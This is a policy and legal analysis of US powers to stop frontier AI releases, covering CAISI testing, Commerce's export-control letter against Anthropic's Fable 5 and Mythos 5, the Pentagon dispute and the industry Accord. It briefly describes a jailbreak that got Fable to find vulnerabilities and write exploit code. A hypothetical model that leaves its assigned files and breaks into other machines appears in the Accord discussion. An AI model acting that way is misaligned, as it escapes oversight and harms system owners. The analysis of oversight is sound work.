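The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, was testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to new models in 2024. In May 2026 it made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the administration's AI policy.

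By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators could see what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The work also extends beyond hacking. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security concerns. A developer worried about biological weapons could therefore have CAISI test its model even if the NSA's threshold did not cover it.

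The published terms do not let CAISI delay a release. NIST's announcement covers evaluation, research and information-sharing, and the only result it mentions for the models is "voluntary product improvements". The contracts may contain more, but it would be surprising if the announcement left out a government power to hold back a product. The Washington Examiner reported that officials "are not blocking releases", though it said the reviews could affect how and when models came out. That could easily happen without any power to delay, since a company might well cancel a launch if CAISI's staff told it a few days beforehand that they had got past its safeguards in an hour.

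Trump's order does not name CAISI. It gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role, although CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and the NSA's benchmark did not yet exist. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

### How voluntary is it in practice?

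The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI agreed to an official request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The Center sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that declines a request. Thierer, who usually wants less regulation than the Center, also calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

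They are probably right about the pressure. A company that has just seen a competitor lose two products will think carefully before refusing the same officials a month of access. But this kind of threat is a poor substitute for a duty to halt, because nobody has told developers which test results would lead the government to act. The imagined developer could give the NSA its model, receive an alarming score, and have no way to predict from the order whether it would hear nothing more or another department would order it to stop.

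## What other powers can stop a release?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Commerce relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, but it is doubtful that they cover a chatbot's answers.

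### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations to use in defending computer systems.

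Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

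After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license to make either model available to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had received only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

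Commerce's order cut off only foreigners, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### Eighteen days of controls

A US official confirmed the next day that the letter came from Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). News Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

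Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to stop, and who would decide when the model could return. They requested answers by 26 June.

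On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. He wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. It was odd to restore Mythos first, because the reported jailbreak concerned Fable, and Mythos was the same model with fewer safeguards. But the government could vet a short list of Mythos users, which it could not do for the public.

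Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### What changed before Fable came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The word "approve" suggests a less voluntary system than the June order had promised.

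It is less clear that Fable had been dangerous. Anthropic tested several other models, including some much weaker than Fable, and reported that every one could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, attackers could still get from other models whatever they lost when Fable was taken away. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had good reason to play down the problem, but CAISI's reported verdict on the old safeguards is awkward for Commerce, because CAISI is part of Commerce.

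Officials have published no evidence on the other side. At a July hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and mentioned CAISI.

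The government still has a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic says the model underneath Fable can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A small weakness in its safeguards might do little harm, but an official could fairly worry that someone would soon find a larger one. Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over minor ones would halt almost every new release. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute.

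The dispute would have been easier to settle with an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first. The scale may well favor Anthropic, which drafted it after losing two products, but Commerce did not give the company any scale.

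### How export law reached a chatbot

Commerce sent the letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS administers the act's regulations and normally keeps a list of controlled items that exporters can consult. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of advanced AI models to that list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. So Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a license. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler said BIS does not need their approval to send such a letter.

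Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in Commerce's letter. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users and uses connected with certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreigner. For example, a Canadian nurse asking Fable about her tax return needed a license. Commerce also cited a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the provision's interagency and public notice process.

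A larger problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer who hands a model's weights to a foreign colleague has probably made one, because the weights are the technology. But a customer who types a question into Fable receives only an answer. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

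Commerce's best counterargument is distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model, providing them may amount to slowly transferring the technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can often reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, but the deemed export rules cover only the source code. The comparison is good but not decisive, because a court might think that copying a frontier model matters more than copying ordinary software.

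The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility, which the essay also discusses, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That could justify blocking some answers, such as detailed help with a weapon, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Anthropic still had good reason to obey first and dispute the order later. Willfully violating an order under the Act is a crime, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A manager at Anthropic who thought the letter unlawful could have kept Fable running, but would have risked prison if a court disagreed about the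 meaning of the word "release".

### Why no court settled the question

A customer sued before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform around Fable, asked a judge in Washington on 23 June to vacate the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

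Such a case is hard to win because Congress exempted decisions under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its general provisions on judicial review. A challenger has to show more than poor reasoning, such as a breach of the Constitution or an action clearly outside the statute.

A legal challenge can also become moot before a court rules on it. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left little for a judge to vacate. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department dropped its policy of denying the exporter's license applications. Courts sometimes hear disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a ruling, and Legion could argue that this was one. If courts dismiss such cases, Commerce could impose a ban, withdraw it after obtaining the changes it wants, and use the same doubtful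 legal theory against the next company.

### What an export letter cannot reach

Export law does not let Commerce control Americans' use of an American model in the United States. Lutnick's letter mentioned "in-country" transfers, but the regulations use that phrase for transfers within a foreign country. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A developer that already checked its customers' citizenship and immigration status could have kept serving millions of people in the United States under the same letter.

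If Commerce sent such a letter to the imagined developer, the developer could still launch on schedule for customers it had verified as Americans. Its American engineers could keep training and running the model, but their foreign colleagues would have to stop. That might disrupt the work badly, but it would be a strange safety measure, because a model that breaks into other people's computers is no safer when an American runs it.

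Timing would matter even more for an open-weight model. Commerce would probably have to act before the developer published the weights, because the regulations exempt software that a company has already published widely. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used that exemption, but it seems to fit an open-weight model better, since Fable's users never received Fable itself.

Within those limits, an export letter can affect companies that use a model as well as the one that developed it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to look for internal tools and customer services that automatically passed requests to the models. An American bank with a few foreign contractors, for example, might have had to redesign its software even if Anthropic had kept Fable available to Americans.

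### Why OpenAI agreed to a request

In late June, OpenAI and its partners were affected by a government request made without a letter: OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*; CNA). Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". According to Axios, OpenAI also said, at least publicly, that such reviews were not sustainable.

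Commerce's action against Anthropic presumably made the request hard to refuse, though no public evidence shows that an official threatened OpenAI with the same treatment. OpenAI may also have agreed for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the tests done or to keep the government as a customer. Altman's complaint suggests he minded the choice of customers more than the testing.

Officials need no statute to ask a company to hold back a model, and a company that agrees has no order to challenge in court. But a request works only if the company fears the consequences of refusing or wants to cooperate. A developer with no government contracts or foreign customers could refuse, and officials would then need a legal power to stop the release.

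### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks like a promising alternative. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use it to block many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Biden used it in 2023 to propose reporting rules for cloud providers. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so there would be less argument about whether model access is something the government may restrict.

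But Congress put a limit on the emergency Act that export law lacks. The Berman Amendment stops presidents from using the Act to control "informational materials", and a model's answers look much like information. Legion has already made that argument. Harvard Law Review also considered an existing emergency order on information technology, but that order mainly targets foreign products entering the United States and requires officials to identify particular countries or people as foreign adversaries.

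The government could probably use these powers to stop a hostile state or a named foreign company from getting a model, but they are a poor way to stop an American developer from releasing it to Americans.

### When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits

The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a developer. In its best-known attempt, it pressed a company to allow certain uses of its model that the company had judged unsafe, rather than to hold a model back.

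Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but not those two. Dario Amodei argued that the company's training and testing showed Claude could not yet do these things safely. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

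Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute, and so far has won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The first statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so, and found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might switch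 Claude off during a military operation, but later backed away from this because Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in a version of Claude it had already delivered to the Pentagon, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a new version, but only the Pentagon could stop using the old one.

A different court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon on the second statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, a panel decided by two votes to one that the risk need not come from an adversary or involve a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Its decision depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic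 does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

This reading should worry anyone who wants developers to build safeguards, since almost every safeguard is a refusal that a developer has trained into its model or put around it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argues in its petition for another hearing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers virtually every government contractor. On the other side, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a vendor's restrictions create for the military. He has a point about reliability, since a commander does not want to learn mid-operation what a model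 will refuse to do. But the Pentagon could deal with that by buying a different model, which even Lin said it was free to do.

Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department.

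Losing government business can be expensive, and Anthropic told Lin's court that reviving all the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. But the surviving designation would not stop a public release, because it does not forbid Anthropic from selling Claude to anyone outside the Pentagon's supply chain. A designation would have little effect on a small developer that sells nothing to the government or its contractors.

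### What Youngstown rules out

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is the leading case on whether Trump could have ordered Anthropic to stop without citing a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

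Justice Robert Jackson added a framework for such cases that courts still use. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. An order to cancel a domestic model launch without authorization from Congress would start in the uncertain category, and would look rather like Truman's seizure. The president might claim that the danger to national security was immediate, but Truman made a similar claim about steel in wartime and lost.

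Officials can avoid much of this difficulty by citing a statute, as Commerce did with Fable. A court would then ask whether the statute fits. Even if it doesn't, a *Youngstown* claim may fail, because the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily breach the Constitution. Such a claim failed in California, where Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled for the company on almost everything else but rejected this argument because Anthropic had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's background powers under the Constitution.

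### The free-speech and due-process objections

Anthropic had more success with its First Amendment claim. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon in public. The motive was unusually easy to prove because an internal Pentagon memorandum had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the memorandum's author had also written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with regarding Anthropic as a saboteur.

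The same argument would be harder to make about Fable. No public evidence shows that Lutnick was retaliating, though suspicion is natural because Commerce sent its letter while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. A broader objection is that a ban on access stops people from receiving information, whatever the official's motive. No court has ruled on how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers from export controls.

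The due-process objection fits Fable more closely. Lin ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government branded it a security risk, and that the government had shown no urgent reason to skip these steps. Anthropic also had no chance to respond to the Fable letter before it took effect. Commerce could reply that Fable was already in public use and that waiting a week might have let someone exploit it. That would be a stronger claim to urgency than the Pentagon's, since the Pentagon had been using Claude for nearly a year. But it would depend on the danger being real, and Commerce has not made its evidence public.

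### Do these powers fill the gap?

Kessler thinks BIS can restrict a model's spread, or at least that companies should believe it can. He told Congress that any company thinking of skipping the June order's voluntary path had now seen that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to do so. Commerce took Fable offline within a few hours, faster than any licensing agency is likely to act. It also got a better classifier and promises of earlier access. Few people would have objected to the paperwork if Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared.

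But Kessler's tools work best on a company with a closed model, many foreign customers and no way to check who they are. They are weaker against a purely domestic launch and might leave most of a developer's internal use untouched. Commerce's methods also drew criticism. Tech Policy Press wrote that Lutnick's letter easing the ban on Mythos did little to answer deeper questions about how the government had acted. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected to officials making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. An official who can ban a model without giving reasons can use that power to punish a critic or help a rival as well as to protect the public.

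Kessler said that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Commerce acted against Fable after Amazon's researchers had found a problem and the government had heard about it. If the imagined developer found a danger in its own unreleased model, it would get no letter unless someone told the government, and none of the powers that Commerce or the Pentagon used requires the developer to report it.

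## What have companies promised, and were the promises kept?

Developers have publicly promised some things that federal law does not plainly require. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would test their models before release and share what they learned. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below certain limits. In September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the Accord, which is mostly about internal controls and audits. Only the Seoul promise mentions stopping, and it lets each company set its own limits and judge whether a model exceeds them.

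### What the companies told the White House in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises. Biden said in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that social media had shown the harm powerful technology can do "without the right safeguards in place". Officials did not expect promises to be enough, and said in the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that they would also develop an executive order and pursue legislation.

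The companies committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", but the commitment did not require good results before release. They also agreed to share information with governments and each other about managing risks, including information about attempts to get around safeguards.

The promise closest to a condition on release concerned model weights. The companies agreed that it was vital to release weights only "when intended and when security risks are considered", which still allows a company to consider a risk, accept it and release the weights.

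The full document contained eight commitments, including one to publish a report on the capabilities, limitations and safety tests of each significant new model. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other models then on the market. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so by their own terms the commitments still apply, even though Trump revoked the executive order that followed them.

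Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

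### The promise to stop

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Zhipu of China and Mistral of France. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to identify the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them.

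The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risks below their thresholds. This goes well beyond the 2023 promises because it specifies when a company must act and what it must do. It also covers development, so a company that cancelled the launch but kept training the model would break the commitment.

The promise lacks the other three parts of a duty to halt: a right for outsiders to check the company's assessment, a power for them to order it to stop, and a penalty for carrying on. The trigger is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the imagined developer's framework sets the intolerable level at a model that can attack a well-defended network from start to finish without human help, and its model breaks into 40 of 100 programs in a test. The company has to decide whether that is close enough to count. It may proceed if it judges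 that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold, and it can also rewrite the threshold.

The promise may still affect decisions inside a company. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can cite a public commitment that the chief executive has endorsed, which is a stronger argument than a personal worry.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the first set of eight commitments into a detailed rubric. They then scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half.

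Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The average was 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54 percent. Weight security matters for halting because a developer that decides not to release a dangerous model achieves little if somebody steals it. But a zero shows only that a company had disclosed nothing that earned a point. It may have had excellent security that it didn't disclose.

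Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that outsiders can verify. They also thought some commitments were too vague, and that policymakers should take more account of the supply chain, since some companies build products on models that others have trained. A company that did not train its model can hardly publish results from tests run during training.

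The companies did not promise in 2023 to hold back unsafe models, so none of these scores measures whether they would. OpenAI could have released an unsafe model and still scored 100 percent.

### Scoring the Seoul frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent.

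These scores are low, but the criteria were demanding. They included setting quantitative limits on acceptable risk, which is much easier for an industry with decades of accident records than for one whose worst accidents have not happened yet. It is harder to excuse the companies' general failure to specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. They had promised in Seoul to set thresholds and explain what they would do on reaching them, so a framework that doesn't say when development would pause leaves out much of what the promise was for.

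The SaferAI study assessed what companies had written, but a company can write a good framework and ignore it. It would be more useful to know whether any company has judged a model to be over its threshold and continued anyway. No company has publicly admitted doing so, but companies judge their own models, so an outsider would probably need a leak to discover a breach.

### Three late or missing reports

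A missing report is the easiest broken promise to spot, because anyone can see that a company has released a model without one. Three cases from 2025 show how the companies responded when people noticed.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short report on it, known as a model card, on 16 April. By then, it had already opened the model to free Gemini users. Google said that the release was experimental and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

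OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers that April without a safety report. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". This was a fair reading of the 2023 commitments, which covered only models beyond the existing frontier, but critics pointed out that GPT-4.1 was better at programming than some of OpenAI's earlier models. In May, OpenAI published a web page with some of its safety test results.

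The most serious of these cases was xAI's. The company published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, but it applied only to models that xAI was not yet developing. xAI gave itself three months to finish the document and missed that deadline too. On 9 July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. It released its finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

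None of the three companies withdrew its model or paid a penalty. The press criticized them, which may have sped up some of the paperwork.

Google and OpenAI relied on how they applied the words "experimental" and "frontier" to their own models, rather than claiming a right to break their promises. A company that had promised to halt the *release* of an unsafe *frontier* model could use the same two words to avoid stopping. It is also discouraging that companies in a hurry failed to publish a document on time, because postponing a launch is a much bigger sacrifice. Still, a company that is careless about paperwork might take a real danger seriously.

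### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord is a single page. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the "super intelligence" in its title is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a reference to a future machine cleverer than any human.

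National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of controls and audits that the signatories agreed every company working on frontier models should have. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as the company intends. They should catch dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and stop models from breaking into computer systems they weren't meant to enter. They apply during training as well as deployment, so they cover internal use, which the June order does not. This layer covers both parts of the imagined developer's finding.

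The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls and detection methods work as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and is responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the problems they identify.

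### Does any layer require a company to stop?

No layer expressly requires a company to stop a release. The board committee's duty comes closest, because the committee must ensure that problems are remedied, and sometimes the only remedy is to wait. But if the committee learned ten days before launch that the model leaves its assigned files and breaks into other machines, it could postpone the launch, or let it go ahead with extra monitoring and a plan to fix the fault in the next version. Either could count as a remedy, and the committee decides which is good enough.

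The first layer's promise about hacking can be read more strictly. On this reading, a company violates the promise if it knows its model breaks into other systems and keeps running it on machines connected to the internet. It would have to stop until it had fixed or contained the model. This reading seems closer to the purpose of the promise, but the Accord gives nobody outside the company authority to insist on it.

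The signatories could have given their board committees an explicit power to stop a launch. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety committee would have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The commitment could have included a sentence asking the other companies to do the same.

In Seoul, five of the Accord's six signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had already made a stronger promise about halting. They committed not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Accord does not cancel or repeat that commitment.

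### Who learns of a bad result

Under the Accord, unfavorable findings go to the board committee and may go no further, because none of the four layers obliges companies to share them with the government, customers or the public. In this respect the Accord demands less than Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report red-team results to the government.

The Accord's combination of internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee closely resembles the way listed companies check their finances. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act that the company's leaders are not dealing with must report formally to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the Commission, even if the auditor resigns. The Accord gives an AI auditor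 no such route to a regulator when the board ignores its warnings.

The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls work, not whether the model is safe to release. If the developer's monitoring catches every time the model leaves its limits, the internal team records each one correctly, and the committee reads the report and approves the launch anyway, the auditor could truthfully conclude that the company's monitoring and detection worked perfectly.

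### The case for letting companies police themselves

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A reasonable argument for this approach is that the companies know far more about their models than regulators do and that, as Cairncross pointed out, rules go out of date. The National Law Review makes both points and adds that an outside audit addresses an obvious weakness of self-regulation, since managers should not be the only people who decide whether their own controls work.

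In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves other questions of AI governance unanswered. Zuckerberg described the Accord more modestly as a starting point for industry-wide standards.

Involving the board is perhaps the best part of the plan. The executive in charge of a launch can ignore warnings from a safety team that reports only to them, but directors can overrule or replace executives. A written report also makes it hard for directors to claim later that they did not know, which may matter if a court asks whether the company took reasonable care.

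Speed is a better argument for choosing a voluntary agreement over a statute, which might take Congress years, than over an executive order. BIS sent its mandatory survey 88 days after Biden signed the 2023 order. The Accord's signatories have until 31 December 2026, 93 days after they signed, to hire an auditor.

### The main weaknesses

The National Law Review notes that the Accord imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. The Accord does not identify the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. A company presumably chooses and pays its own auditor, who has some reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but a regulator oversees their work.

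A board committee may not be very independent if one person controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could remove directors who blocked a launch he wanted. They might block it anyway, and he might respect them for it, but a safeguard that depends on this is not very reliable.

The list of signatories is also shorter than it should be. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting, but neither signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the text is worded as if it came from everyone "training and deploying frontier models". Many more companies deploy models than train them, and it is unclear whether those that did not sign the document will follow it.

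Antitrust law might make a stronger agreement harder to reach. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If competitors agreed not to release a certain kind of model, a court might regard that as a safety measure or as an agreement to restrict supply. A company that decided alone to hold back its own unsafe model would face much less legal risk. Congress could protect genuine safety agreements from antitrust liability, but the Accord cannot.

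According to Crowell & Moring, the signatories' text suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, but does not support immediate legislation. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes several similar ideas, such as internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

For two months the Accord had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, officials met representatives of the six companies and agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a board review. The meeting "adds heft to the agreement", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control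 Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines at least make some failures easier to see.

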